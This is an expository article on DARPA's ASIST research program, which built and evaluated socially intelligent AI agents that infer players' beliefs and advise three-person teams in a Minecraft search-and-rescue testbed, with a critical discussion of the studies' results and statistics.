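# DARPA's ASIST program: building and testing socially intelligent AI advisors for human teams

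## The program's aims, participants and Minecraft testbed

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US Department of Defense. From 2019 DARPA paid universities and companies to build software agents that could watch people at work, infer what each person knew, believed and intended, and use those inferences to help the group. Participants played search-and-rescue and, later, bomb-disposal missions in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. The agents did not play, but only observed and answered questions about the players in the early studies and advised the team in the later ones.

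In March 2019, DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019), the solicitation that invited groups to apply, said that AI systems still had little understanding of people, the most important part of their surroundings. DARPA's *Using AI to Build Better Human-Machine Teams* (2019), a news release published three days later, called this the single biggest obstacle to effective human-machine teaming. Aptima (2020), the company that later led the program's evaluations, gave the example of an AI system that can plan a fast route to victims in a collapsing building but cannot understand why the rescue team leaves that route or predict where the team will go next. These judgments date from about three years before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use.

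### Theory of mind and shared mental models

The program draws on two ideas from psychology. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and use these to predict their actions. A shared mental model is team members' common understanding of their task, roles and plan.

Suppose a medic and an engineer are searching a damaged building, and a badly hurt victim lies behind a blocked corridor. The medic sees the engineer walk straight past it. If she concludes that he does not know about the victim and will keep walking unless someone tells him, she is using theory of mind. A computer system that draws the same conclusion from his movements has machine theory of mind. The two people have a shared mental model once both understand that he will clear the corridor and she will meet him at the victim. Without that shared model, each can act sensibly on what they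 know and still leave the victim untreated. Joshua Elliott, the DARPA manager who ran the program, and Sandberg used a similar medic and engineer in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2021) to explain that an agent should learn what a well-aligned team looks like, notice when the members' models diverge, and decide when and how to step in.

The program's papers call such a system an "ASI agent". ASI stands for artificial social intelligence here, not artificial superintelligence, its usual meaning in writing about AI safety.

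Machine theory of mind already existed in 2019, but only for small, simple environments. Elliott (2019), in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, a talk to prospective applicants, used a puzzle with three possible food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) and only two parking spaces. Someone who walks past the Korean truck, finds the Lebanese one in the far space and turns back to the Korean was probably hoping for the Mexican. To have a Bayesian model solve this, the programmer specifies the map, what the person can see and the assumption that she acts rationally. The model then infers the preferences and beliefs that best explain her path. Elliott objected that the programmer had to build the environment by hand, that the observations were perfect and came through a single channel, and that these models did not represent groups. He wanted agents that learned their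 own representations from noisy data of several kinds and could apply them to teams. He also wanted them to contribute to teamwork, "not (necessarily) taskwork", which is why an ASIST agent ended up more like a coach than a fourth player.

### How DARPA divided the work

DARPA split the program into three technical areas and funded separate organizations, which it calls performers, to do each.

Technical Area 1 covered agent architectures. An agent had to use what it could observe to infer what it could not, such as a teammate's knowledge, strategy and goals, and then predict in real time what the person would do and need. It also had to cope with perturbations, which are sudden changes that the experimenters imposed on a team, such as a new mission goal or a change in the building's structure. DARPA excluded robots and other agents that act in the physical world, and it did not want to pay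 for new sensors.

Technical Area 2, cognitive modeling of individuals and teams, went mostly to social and cognitive scientists, who were to supply theories of teamwork that the agent builders could use and hypotheses about trust, communication and similar matters that the experiments could test. DARPA required them to register each hypothesis in a repository in advance, with the direction and approximate size of the effect they expected. DARPA said it was concerned about ambiguity in the claims, and Elliott and Sandberg later tied the practice to rigor and reproducibility. There is a strong case for preregistration in a program like this one because a single team session produces hundreds of survey answers and thousands of game events. Some comparisons will look significant by chance, and a researcher who chooses a hypothesis after seeing the data can nearly always find one that fits. DARPA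 also said it would judge these groups on the theories they invalidated as well as those they validated. By July 2021 they had registered 47 hypotheses for the program's first study and 58 for its second.

Technical Area 3 covered environment and evaluation, and DARPA planned a single award for it. The winner would build the testbed, recruit the participants and run every confirmatory experiment. An organization could apply in all three areas, but if DARPA picked it as evaluator, it could do no work in the other two. DARPA cited a conflict of interest, because an evaluator with its own agent in the comparison or its own theory under test would have a stake in the result. The separation was not complete, since agent builders and social scientists sat on the working groups that settled the tasks, the measures and the data feed, and so helped to shape the tests of their own work.

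### The plan and what happened to it

The plan covered 48 months in three phases. Agents would work with one person for the first 15 months, with several people in teams of up to ten for the next 15, and with complex teams whose members had specialized roles and skills for the final 18. Each phase would include two evaluations, a simpler one and a harder one with more kinds of perturbation.

By July 2021 DARPA had revised this plan. Elliott and Sandberg described the phases as passive, active and generalization. Agents would first watch, then intervene, then show that they could do so in new missions and environments. Elliott and Sandberg said that success in the first year had allowed a faster move to complex teams. They also gave targets for the agents, whose inferences and predictions were to be comparable to those of a human coach. In the active phase, more than 75 percent of users were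 to use the agent and report trusting it, and teams with an agent were to adapt to a perturbation in 30 percent less time than an all-human team. In the generalization phase, these targets rose to 95 percent and 60 percent.

At that point DARPA still expected to reach a Study 6. The published record shows four main studies.

| Study | Testbed version | Players | Mission | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
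| 1 | Falcon | One | Search and rescue | Observed and inferred |
| 2 | Saturn | Teams of three | Search and rescue | Observed and inferred |
| 3 | Saturn+ | Teams of three | Search and rescue | Advised |
| 4 | Dragon | Teams of three | Bomb disposal | Advised |

So the program introduced multi-person teams and distinct roles sooner than planned, but its teams were always much smaller than ten. Its results may not extend to teams of that size, since three people can keep track of one another in ways that ten cannot.

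The program began in fall 2019 and ended between late 2023 and mid-2024. University of Arizona's *New ASIST/ToMCAT Grant* (2019) announced a 48-month award in November 2019, but *TomCat*, the Arizona group's project page, gives the length of the same award as 4.5 years. University of Central Florida's *DARPA ASIST* lists an award running from October 2019 to December 2023. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the program's span as fall 2019 to summer 2024, though the end date was then a forecast. An extension of some months would reconcile most of these differences.

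### The participants

Freeman and colleagues counted 320 people from 31 organizations in the program. Six groups built agents: the University of Arizona, the University of Southern California, Carnegie Mellon University, Charles River Analytics, the research company SIFT, and the company DOLL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their methods included Bayesian networks, neural networks and story understanding.

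Another six groups contributed social science. One, at the University of Central Florida under Stephen Fiore and Ivan Garibay, studied macrocognition, or how teams build knowledge together when facing an unfamiliar problem. Another was probably a Carnegie Mellon group separate from the agent builders there. The university's *CMU Team Uses AI to Help Machines Play Nice with Humans* describes a DARPA grant for work on collective intelligence and theory of mind.

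Aptima led the evaluation, working with Arizona State University and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes preregistration. Arizona State's Center for Human, Artificial Intelligence, and Robot Teaming built the Minecraft environment.

The available sources give the amounts of some awards but no total budget. Arizona received $7.5 million and Central Florida $1.5 million. Spice and Young (2020), in *DARPA Project Aims To Use Machine Social Intelligence to Improve Teamwork*, put the Carnegie Mellon agent project at $6.6 million, and Arizona State University's *Testing human teammates in Minecraft* gives about $3 million for that university's share of the evaluation. The agent builders' awards were larger than Central Florida's, which is consistent with DARPA's plan for "many smaller awards" in social science.

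### How the testbed works

Corral, Tatapudi and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Synthetic Task Environment to Support Artificial Social Intelligence Research*, wrote that they built the rescue task to produce situations in which a good observer could show theory of mind and a poor one would fail. The task did this mainly by giving players different information. In Saturn, for instance, the three players received maps with different gaps, and one player's legend swapped the meanings of two of the marker blocks that players left for one another. A player could therefore act on a false belief and leave traces of it in the data.

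Saturn+ gave each player a role. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes it in most detail. Lixiao Huang was one of the Arizona State evaluators, so this is partly the builders' own account. The medic stabilizes victims and can tell what injuries they have. The engineer clears rubble and knows which rooms are likely to trap a teammate. The transporter carries victims fastest and can detect from the doorway whether a room holds any. Victims with minor or moderate wounds earn 10 points each. A critical victim earns 50, but the medic cannot wake one without a second player present, and each type of victim must go to its own safe zone. Players who split up cover more ground and collect small rewards, but to collect the large ones they have to know where their teammates are and what they are about to do. Each team played two 17-minute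 missions. The first two minutes of each were for planning, according to *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of the teams' conversations. During play the experimenters could bring down new rubble or cut the signal to the players' maps.

The testbed runs on Minecraft 1.11.2, an old release, because Project Malmo, Microsoft's open-source platform for AI research in the game, depends on it. The evaluators added a message bus, a common channel on which every part of the testbed publishes events. When a player finds a victim, marks a doorway or springs a trap, the testbed sends a timestamped message. Each agent connects to the bus as a service and subscribes to the messages it needs. In the later studies, agents also sent their advice through the testbed.

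The agents thus worked from a clean log of events rather than from the screen. According to *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents*, the people who answered the same questions in Study 1 had to watch video. Any comparison between the agents and these people must account for that difference.

The social scientists' theories were added to the testbed by the same route, through modules called analytic components. Each module reads the game data, computes a measure of teamwork and publishes it for agents to use during the mission. Some measures are simple, such as the delay between finding and rescuing a victim. Others are based on a theory, such as a leadership score or the share of time that players spend on work suited to their role. Study 1 had two analytic components and Study 2 had five.

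Surveys collected information that game logs could not. In Study 2, participants answered 469 survey items on 22 constructs. The full procedure took about three and a half hours and included training and a competency test. The evaluators also recorded video and the players' speech. Freeman and colleagues reported 2,079 files and 280 gigabytes of data for Study 2 alone.

Dragon, the Study 4 version of the testbed, changed both the mission and the way data was collected. Players joined an online waiting room that handled registration, consent and surveys. The system then formed teams on a first-come basis and assigned each team to its own server. Sessions could run in parallel at any hour with no experimenter present. Players typed messages to one another, so the agents did not have to interpret speech, and players could answer an agent's advice from a fixed set of replies.

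### Remote play and public data

Researchers originally planned to collect much richer data in person. Blue (2020), in *Grant to Fund Development of Socially Savvy Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the Arizona group planned to record players' faces, voices, eye movements and heartbeats, and to fit them with caps that measured brain activity. Because of COVID-19, the evaluators turned a planned in-person trial of the testbed into a virtual hackathon for more than 100 researchers in June 2020. All the participants in Study 2, recruited through Reddit, Discord and Arizona State, played remotely, without brain-imaging caps. DARPA had asked from the start for a core set of data channels that would work with teams whose members were in different places, and those channels became the basis of the main studies.

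DARPA suggested Minecraft as an example testbed in 2019, and Aptima had announced it by January 2020, before the pandemic. Myke Cohen, a doctoral student on the project, nevertheless describes the game as part of the response to the pandemic in Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*. The pandemic did change recruitment. Nancy Cooke, who led Arizona State's part, says studies of teams usually have too few participants for reliable statistics because several people have to be free at the same time. Online competitions with prizes for high scorers eased that problem, but they drew people who already played Minecraft. Everyone in Study 2 claimed experience with the game, and the average age was 22.

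The ASU Library Research Data Repository holds public datasets from Studies 2, 3 and 4. Arizona State counts 1,160 games and calls the collection the largest public dataset on human-AI teams. If each mission counts as one game, Studies 2 and 3 account for about 360 of them (68 and 113 teams, with two missions each), and most of the rest presumably came from Dragon. The testbed code is also open source, except for Minecraft itself. Researchers outside the program have since used the recordings. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), for example, checked simulated teams against real ASIST teams.

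## Tests of whether agents could infer what players knew

In Studies 1 and 2, the agents only observed. The evaluators controlled what each player learned before a mission, so they could check an agent's inference about what a player knew against what they had taught that player.

### Study 1: single players with different training

Huang and colleagues (2023) describe the first study in *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents*. Fifty-seven people each played three 10-minute missions alone, searching a damaged building that held 34 victims. Twenty-four were low-value victims, each worth 10 points and treatable in 7.5 seconds. The other ten were high-value victims, each worth 30 points and treatable in 15 seconds, but they died five minutes into the mission. Treating a high-value victim earned 2 points per second, compared with 1.33 for a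 low-value one, so a player who knew this had good reason to find the high-value victims first.

The game also gave a signal at the door of each room: the chat window showed "beep" if the room held only low-value victims and "beep beep" if it held at least one high-value victim. Every player received the signal, but the evaluators explained both the signal and the victim values to nineteen players, only the values to another nineteen, and neither to nineteen more. No group learned only the signal, because a player who can tell the victims apart but does not know their values has no reason to prioritize either type.

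Training changed how people played. Average scores were 398 points for players with both kinds of training, 366 for those taught only the values, and 342 for those taught neither. But players' behavior did not always reflect their training. One player who knew the values saved whichever victim came first and looked untrained. Another, who had learned neither, treated only high-value victims for the first five minutes, perhaps just because those victims were about to die. Cases like these limit how well any observer could infer what a player had been taught.

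At three pauses in each mission and again at the end, the agents inferred which training the player had received. They also predicted, each time a victim came into view, whether the player would rescue that victim next.

### How the agents drew their inferences

Most of the agents weighed competing explanations of a player's behavior by probability. A small example shows the principle, with likelihoods invented for illustration. The agent starts with a probability of one third for each training condition. The player then reaches a room whose signal means "only low-value victims" and walks past. Suppose a player who understands the signal does this with probability 0.8, and a player who does not understand it with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

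(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.57

If the player skips a second such room, the probability of signal training rises to 0.78. If she then enters a third, it drops back to 0.50. The other two conditions remain equally likely throughout, because skipping rooms does not help to distinguish them. The agent needs different evidence to do that, such as whether the player passes a low-value victim in plain sight while high-value victims are still alive. The calculation also assumes that the two skips are independent once the player's training is known. If rubble blocked both doors, the skips would not be good evidence of her training.

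*Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports a Carnegie Mellon pilot that tried a similar procedure with eight players. The program had to infer whether a player was treating critical victims first or treating victims in the order they were found. It gave the two strategies equal weight at the start, raised the first when the player ignored a less injured victim, and raised the second when the player treated one on sight. It was right 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for a neural network that had to learn from data what counted as evidence. The researchers had told the first program exactly what to look for, and they treated its score as an upper bound. Its advantage almost disappeared when the task was to predict the player's next location (68.5 percent against 67.0). The researchers found it much harder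 to say in advance which evidence mattered for that task.

The six ASIST agents differed mainly in what counted as an explanation. Freeman and colleagues briefly describe all six as they were in Study 2.

Arizona used dynamic Bayes networks, which link hidden quantities, such as a player's beliefs, to visible ones, such as her actions. The links repeat at every time step so that probabilities carry forward. The University of Southern California built a set of candidate decision models, each describing a player who pursues goals with incomplete information. The models are recursive because each contains models of the player's teammates, including what they will probably do. The agent shifted probability toward the candidates whose choices matched the player's. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) gives a simple example, in which a medic cares most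 about rescuing victims and an explorer cares most about searching but also responds to the medic's calls for help. Charles River Analytics used probabilistic programming, in which developers write a program that generates behavior from goals and beliefs, with some randomness. Inference software then works backward from the observed behavior to the goals and beliefs that probably produced it.

SIFT's agent interpreted players' behavior using an action grammar, which specifies how small steps combine into larger tasks, much as words combine into phrases. For example, clearing rubble, entering a room and treating someone might all be parts of one rescue. The agent searched for several ways to parse what the players had done, each with its own account of what every player believed. It then added up the weights of the accounts that agreed.

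The agent from DOLL and MIT composed a story for each player and used it to explain the past and predict what came next. It combined this with inverse planning, which infers a person's wants and beliefs from her path, as in the food-truck puzzle. Inverse planning is difficult because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Yang, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Knowledge from Behavior in Search-and-rescue Tasks*, addressed this in the Minecraft task by simplifying the map and the rewards together.

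Carnegie Mellon used a modular neural network. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) describes a version tested on the single-player task. One module keeps a map of what the player has seen and fades it over time. A second infers where the player wants to go, and a third plans the route. Only the second is a neural network, and it had no training labels because nobody recorded where players wanted to go. The researchers instead sampled possible destinations, used the route planner to produce an action for each, and trained another network to infer destinations from actions.

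This model predicted the next room or victim correctly 73 percent of the time on recordings it had not seen. Accuracy rose to 84 percent when the researchers forced the network to organize its internal representation around ten named concepts, including the player's training condition. When they left out the training conditions, accuracy was 69 percent, or 78 percent if they started from the network they had already trained. Much of the gain therefore depended on representing what the player knew. The named concepts were also meant to help an advisor decide what to tell a player. If the network predicts that a player will pass a door, and the concept that weighs most in that prediction is that she does not know what the beep means, an advisor could tell her.

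### The agents outscored the observers in Study 1

Only three of the six agents answered the same questions as the human observers. Guessing would give 33 percent on the training condition.

| | Training condition | Next victim |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers (average of three) | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| Agent 6 (group not named) | 64% | 76% |
| Arizona | 80% | 96% |

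The individual observers scored 65.8, 58.9 and 60.2 percent on the training condition, so the best observer barely outscored the weakest agent.

The comparison between the agents and the human observers was uneven. The observers, graduate students who had worked on the program for months, watched hours of screen recordings in real time and could not replay them. During the pauses, they also heard players say which type of victim they would save next, which may have hurt more than it helped. One player said he would go for high-value victims and then treated a low-value one he came across. Some players later explained that a victim they passed might be hard to find again. The agents also had the event log and some survey answers, which the observers never had, and this may account for part of the agents' lead. But the observers, unlike the agents, could improve from one player to the next,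 because they learned the true condition after finishing each player.

The agent builders supplied their own accuracy figures. Arizona's 96 percent came from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on most of the data and test it on the rest. The table is better evidence that players' training can be detected in the event log than of how the agents rank.

A high accuracy figure can also mean little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial rule. In *Multi-Timescale Modeling of Human Behavior*, Basavaraj, Pyarelal and Carter (2022) used the Study 3 recordings to predict which of 11 activities a player would be engaged in over the next 30 seconds. Their model was right 71 percent of the time. That is about 62 percentage points better than random guessing, which would be right about 9 percent of the time, but only 18 points better than always answering "walking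 along a corridor", which was right 53 percent of the time.

The human observer baseline also has weaknesses. In *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks*, Li, Zheng and colleagues gave 50 online workers recordings from the pilot version of the task. The workers were right 74 percent of the time about whether a player knew the victim values but only 46 percent about whether she knew the beep, slightly worse than a coin toss. They were right only 31 percent of the time about whether a player would enter a door, so far below half that they must have been making a consistent mistake. One likely reason is that players forgot things. Among players who thought aloud, remarks that could contain a false belief were twice as common in the second half of a mission as in the first (34.8 percent against 17.0), and these players went back to rooms they had already searched. An observer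 cannot see that a player has forgotten a room until she returns to it.

Li, Zheng and colleagues warn that many different accounts of what a player is thinking can predict the same action, so an agent can predict an action correctly while misjudging the reason for it. This warning applies to both studies.

### Study 2: teams with conflicting information

Study 2 made the task harder by adding teammates. Freeman and colleagues analyzed 64 teams of three that each played two 15-minute missions. They kept 24 of the 128 missions out of the agents' training data and used them to test agents and observers.

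Study 2 used the Saturn maps and marker legends, which differed between players. Each map showed victims and rubble in only two of the building's six regions, one that was on all three maps and one that was only on that player's. No map showed victims or rubble in the remaining two regions. On two players' legends, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here", but the third player's legend reversed them. Marker 3 meant a critical victim for everyone. The evaluators did not tell the players that their information differed.

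The reversed legend creates a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. In the test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own basket. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look in her basket, even though the child knows the marble is no longer there.

Each time the player with the reversed legend came to a teammate's marker, the agents had to predict whether that player would enter the room. Suppose Red has the common legend and Blue the reversed one. Red searches a room, finds nobody and places marker 1 outside. An agent that considers only the fact that the room is empty, or applies Red's legend to everyone, predicts that Blue will walk past. An agent that tracks Blue's belief predicts that Blue will go in, because marker 1 means a victim in Blue's legend. If Red instead places marker 2 outside a room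 with a victim, Blue thinks the room is empty and leaves the victim behind.

This was one of four measures. The evaluators kept the number small so that the agent builders would have time to develop abilities outside the tests.

| What the agent predicted or inferred | When | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The team's final score | Three times per mission | 0 |
| Which map each player had | Three times per mission | 1/6 |
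| Which player had the reversed legend | Three times per mission | 1/3 |
| Whether that player would enter a marked room | At each marker | Random choice between entering and not entering |

The last three are simple accuracies. For the team score, the evaluators divided the typical size of an agent's error (the root mean square) by the average team score and subtracted the result from one. If teams averaged 500 points, an agent that was typically off by 100 would get 0.8.

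### Humans came first, by an uncertain margin

The human baseline beat every agent on all four measures, the reverse of Study 1. Its average rank was 1.0, compared with 4.2 for the agents. Humans and agents both did better than guessing in nearly all cases, with an average gain of 0.47 for the humans and 0.35 for the agents. No agent was consistently the best of the six. The agents were furthest behind on the two measures involving false beliefs, which are closest to what psychologists mean by theory of mind.

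The ranks make the gap look larger than it is. If one human baseline comes first among seven entries every time, the six agents share places two to seven and must average about 4.5, whatever the margin. The gain over guessing is more informative, but the "guessing" baseline is easy to beat on the team-score measure. A score of zero on that measure means an error as large as the average score itself, and someone who predicted the average for every team would normally do far better without watching any missions.

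The agents predicted the team's final score at minutes 4, 9 and 14, and their predictions improved during a mission. This is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by minute 14 the team has earned nearly all its points, so an agent can do well by adding a little to the current score. Freeman and colleagues raise this possibility. The agents also got better at identifying the reversed legend as a mission went on, which is stronger evidence because that task doesn't get easier just because less time remains. They did not reliably improve at predictions about the maps. Other researchers in the program report that players often ignored their maps, so the players' behavior may have held few clues.

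The human baseline came from only three observers on three of the measures and two on room entry. They watched all three players' screens, saw the players' positions on a building plan, and could hear the team talk, whereas the agents worked mainly from the event feed. This difference matters most for the markers, because a player who discovers the problem is likely to say so. Li, Le and colleagues give a typical remark in *Sequential Theory of Mind Modeling in Team Search and Rescue Tasks*: "Do we have marker number 1 for regular victims?" An observer can learn a great deal from such a remark. Some of the agents processed speech, but the network that Arizona used to identify the reversed legend did not.

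Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, explain how that network worked. They assumed that a player who sees a victim keeps it in mind for about five seconds. If she places marker 2 in that time, she is probably using the common legend, and if she places marker 1, she is probably using the reversed one. The network also kept a separate probability for the meaning the team had adopted, so it could account for a player who used a legend other than her own. It failed mostly when players rarely placed markers or invented new uses for them, as one player did by marking rooms that had rubble to clear.

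Their results complicate the idea that people are better at spotting false beliefs. On 12 first missions that human observers had also judged, the observers identified the player with the reversed legend 33 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and Arizona's agent did so 41 percent of the time, a difference of only one mission. The agent reached 65 percent in cross-validation on 52 other missions, though with wide variation. The observers did better than the agent on missions where they agreed with one another, but there were fewer of these. The 12 missions may well be all the first missions among the 24 in the main evaluation. If so, much of the observers' lead on this question must have come from second missions, or from differences in how the two analyses combined the observers' answers.

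Li, Le and colleagues found that online workers also struggled. They showed four missions to 102 workers, whose majority answers were right 58.5 percent of the time about the marker legends and 20.3 percent about the maps. The researchers' own model scored 70.5 percent on the markers in the same missions, which they described as human-level performance. But the two marker scores measure different things, because the workers had to say which legend each player received at the start, while the model inferred which meaning each player was using at the time.

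Once a team talks, a player's beliefs may no longer match the legend she was given. Players who notice the conflict usually settle on one meaning, and the third player then no longer holds a false belief, even though the legend on her screen has not changed. Soares and colleagues left out second missions because a team may carry over its agreement from the first, so that its behavior no longer reveals who started with which legend. The same agreement can undermine the room-entry test. If an agent fails to detect that Blue's false belief has been corrected, it will still expect Blue to misread Red's marker and will predict the wrong action.

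## Experiments with agents as advisors to live teams

Suppose an agent has inferred that Blue misreads marker 1. In Study 2, it only had to predict which rooms Blue would enter. An advisor has to decide whether to mention the problem, when to do so, and whether to tell Blue, the teammate who places the markers, or everyone. A message that arrives while Blue is carrying a victim may delay the team more than the confusion does. An inference about Blue's legend is either right or wrong, but advice is useful only if the team does better with it than without it. Researchers can't observe the same team both with and without advice, so a test needs comparable teams that received none.

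According to the ASU Library Research Data Repository, the purpose of Study 3 was to test whether agents could build a theory of teams and use it to give or withhold advice.

### Study 3: six agents, a human advisor and no advisor

Each team of a medic, an engineer and a transporter played two 17-minute missions in the Saturn+ building. The players talked over a shared audio channel, while the advisor wrote to them in the game's chat. The experiment had eight conditions: one for each of the six agents, one with a human advisor and one with no advisor.

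The evaluators collected data from 113 teams. After removing duplicates, *TRIBE* counted 111, with 13 in the human-advisor condition and 14 in each of the others, but the University of Southern California (USC) group counted 13 for its own agent.

Neither *TRIBE* nor the USC group says whether the evaluators assigned teams to conditions at random. This matters because the groups were small and seem to have been unequal from the start. USC's teams generally did worse on tests of game skill before the first mission, and *TRIBE* suggests that the no-advisor teams were unusually strong. With 14 teams per group, random assignment can also produce such differences, but it would rule out a systematic cause.

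### How the USC agent chose a message

The USC agent's decision procedure is published in the most detail. In Study 2 the group had modeled each player's goals and expectations of teammates. *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2022) describes the different approach it took for Study 3. The agent had no model of the building, the victims or what any player believed about them. It relied only on the mission clock and the social scientists' analytic components. The researchers hoped this design would let an advisor move to a different task without new reasoning about teamwork.

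Some components described the players before the mission. One from Carnegie Mellon covered anger, anxiety, gaming experience, sense of direction and skill at reading emotions from people's eyes. Another, from the University of Central Florida, rated each player's potential for teamwork and for the task.

Other components followed the mission as it happened. A second Carnegie Mellon module measured the team's effort, its idle time, how much its members talked and how evenly they shared the talking. Cornell's module tracked players' requests to one another and whether they complied, using compliance as a sign of trust. Gallup's module estimated which player the others would see as the leader. A module from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition tracked progress on joint activities, and one from Rutgers recorded, among other things, how long a player in trouble had been waiting.

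The agent used these measures to estimate five team processes that come from research on human teams:

- coordination, or aligning members' actions;
- team monitoring, or helping one another with their tasks;
- systems monitoring, or keeping track of resources and conditions;
- motivating one another and building confidence;
- affect management, or coping together with stress and frustration.

No component measured these processes directly, so the researchers treated them as hidden and used a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a model for choosing actions when the true state of affairs is uncertain. It specifies the possible states, how each action may change them, what observations each state tends to produce, and how much reward each outcome brings. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on the earlier history. The agent's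 belief is a probability for every possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the probability of each state s′:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum over every possible previous state s gives the probability that the team moves to s′. The first factor raises or lowers that probability depending on how likely the observation is in s′. In the USC model, having an anxious player lowers the starting estimate of affect management. If the players then share the talking evenly, the estimate of coordination rises, and if players stand idle, the estimate of systems monitoring falls.

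The agent could send seven kinds of message, each at most once per mission. Each kind became available only under a set condition.

| Message | When it became available | What the model assumed it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, between missions | A player had been stuck in a trap for over 15 seconds | Coordination |
| Cheerleading | A player finished moving a victim to a triage area | Motivation, affect management |
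| Report drop | A player had answered none of a teammate's requests | Team monitoring |
| Early reminder to explore more | 5 minutes into the mission | Systems monitoring |
| Late reminder to explore less | 10 minutes into the mission | Systems monitoring |
| Best practices: someone should help this player | A player was waiting on at least five requests | Coordination |
| Prompt activity | The team had been mostly idle for a sustained period | Team monitoring, coordination |

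Even when a message's condition was met, the agent could stay silent. It compared the expected reward of sending each available message with that of sending none. The reward weighted improvements in all five processes equally and subtracted a penalty for each message, because reading it takes attention.

This example uses invented numbers and includes only the next step. Suppose a message has a 0.8 chance of improving each process it targets, compared with 0.1 if the agent stays silent. Each improvement is worth 1, and each message carries a penalty of 0.5. Cheerleading targets two processes, so its advantage over silence is 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) − 0.5 = 0.9. The best-practices reminder targets one, so its advantage is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If both are available, the agent chooses cheerleading. If the penalty rises to 0.8, cheerleading still has an advantage of 0.6, but the reminder is worse than silence,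 so the agent will not send it.

The researchers also set the model's links and weights by hand, using background knowledge and what they called "significant guesswork". They assumed that every message would probably help and that none would do harm beyond the attention it took, which they acknowledged was an oversimplification. Without a built-in benefit, the agent would not have sent anything.

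The agent sent a "report drop" message to the player whom Gallup's module rated highest for leadership, or to the whole team if nobody stood out.

### Other advisors gave different advice

Other groups tried to base advice on what individual players were thinking. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, describes a coach that uses probabilistic and symbolic models to infer players' goals, strategies, beliefs and mental workload from their actions. Charles River Analytics' *PSI-Coach* combines symbolic AI with machine learning to recognize mental states. Both project descriptions are short, and neither gives a decision procedure that a reader could check.

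*Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) sorts the 2,067 messages that the advisors sent in Study 3 by type. In one message, an advisor told a player to coordinate with the medic, who seemed to be treating victims in the order she found them, whatever their injuries. That advice depends on the kind of inference that Study 1 tested. In another, an advisor told Blue to ask for help with a critical victim. Some agents sent many motivational messages and others sent none. The most common motivational message was the generic "Keep going! Do your best teamwork".

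The agents also differed in how often they intervened. *TRIBE* reports 80 interventions by the USC agent, about three per mission, and 217 by Carnegie Mellon's, about eight per mission.

### Neither the human advisor nor the USC agent raised scores

The human advisor did not significantly improve task performance over having no advisor. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions through Decision-Theoretic Reasoning*, called this surprising. They had noticed the same pattern in the early data and lowered their expectations for their own agent.

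This result is only weak evidence that human advice was useless. If each team counts once, a comparison of 13 teams with 14 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a few chat messages. If the no-advisor teams were also stronger to begin with, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the human advisor. The result does make the human advisor a poor benchmark, because matching an advisor who had no detectable effect doesn't show that an agent helps.

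Teams with the USC agent had the lowest mission scores of all the conditions and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. Pynadath and colleagues gave three likely reasons: the teams were less skilled, the agent intervened least, and it had no model of the task. The study cannot separate these explanations. But the agent sent only about three messages per mission, so it could hardly have caused a large drop by distracting people, and the difference in skill may well account for much of the gap.

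The same teams ranked highest for collective effort, ahead even of those with the human advisor. Effort was one of the measures the researchers expected cheerleading to raise. But the paper does not report a significance test for this result, and with eight conditions and several measures, a condition that is last on one measure can come first on another by chance. The extra effort also did not produce a higher score.

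Apparently no one has published a comparison of average scores across all eight conditions, although the evaluators have released the data needed to calculate them. Pynadath and colleagues also do not report how quickly teams adapted to perturbations, the measure DARPA used for its performance target.

### What happened after individual messages

The USC agent could send each kind of message only once per mission, so the researchers could compare the team's behavior before and after each message. After a "report drop" message, players ignored requests less often in 12 of 18 missions. After a best-practices reminder, the buildup of unmet requests eased in only 2 of 20 missions.

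Twelve out of 18 is not strong evidence that the message helped. If it had no effect and each mission was equally likely to go either way, a result at least that good would occur about 12 percent of the time. Regression to the mean is also a reason to expect improvement without any advice. The agent could send the message only after someone had been ignoring requests, and unusually bad behavior tends to be closer to normal later.

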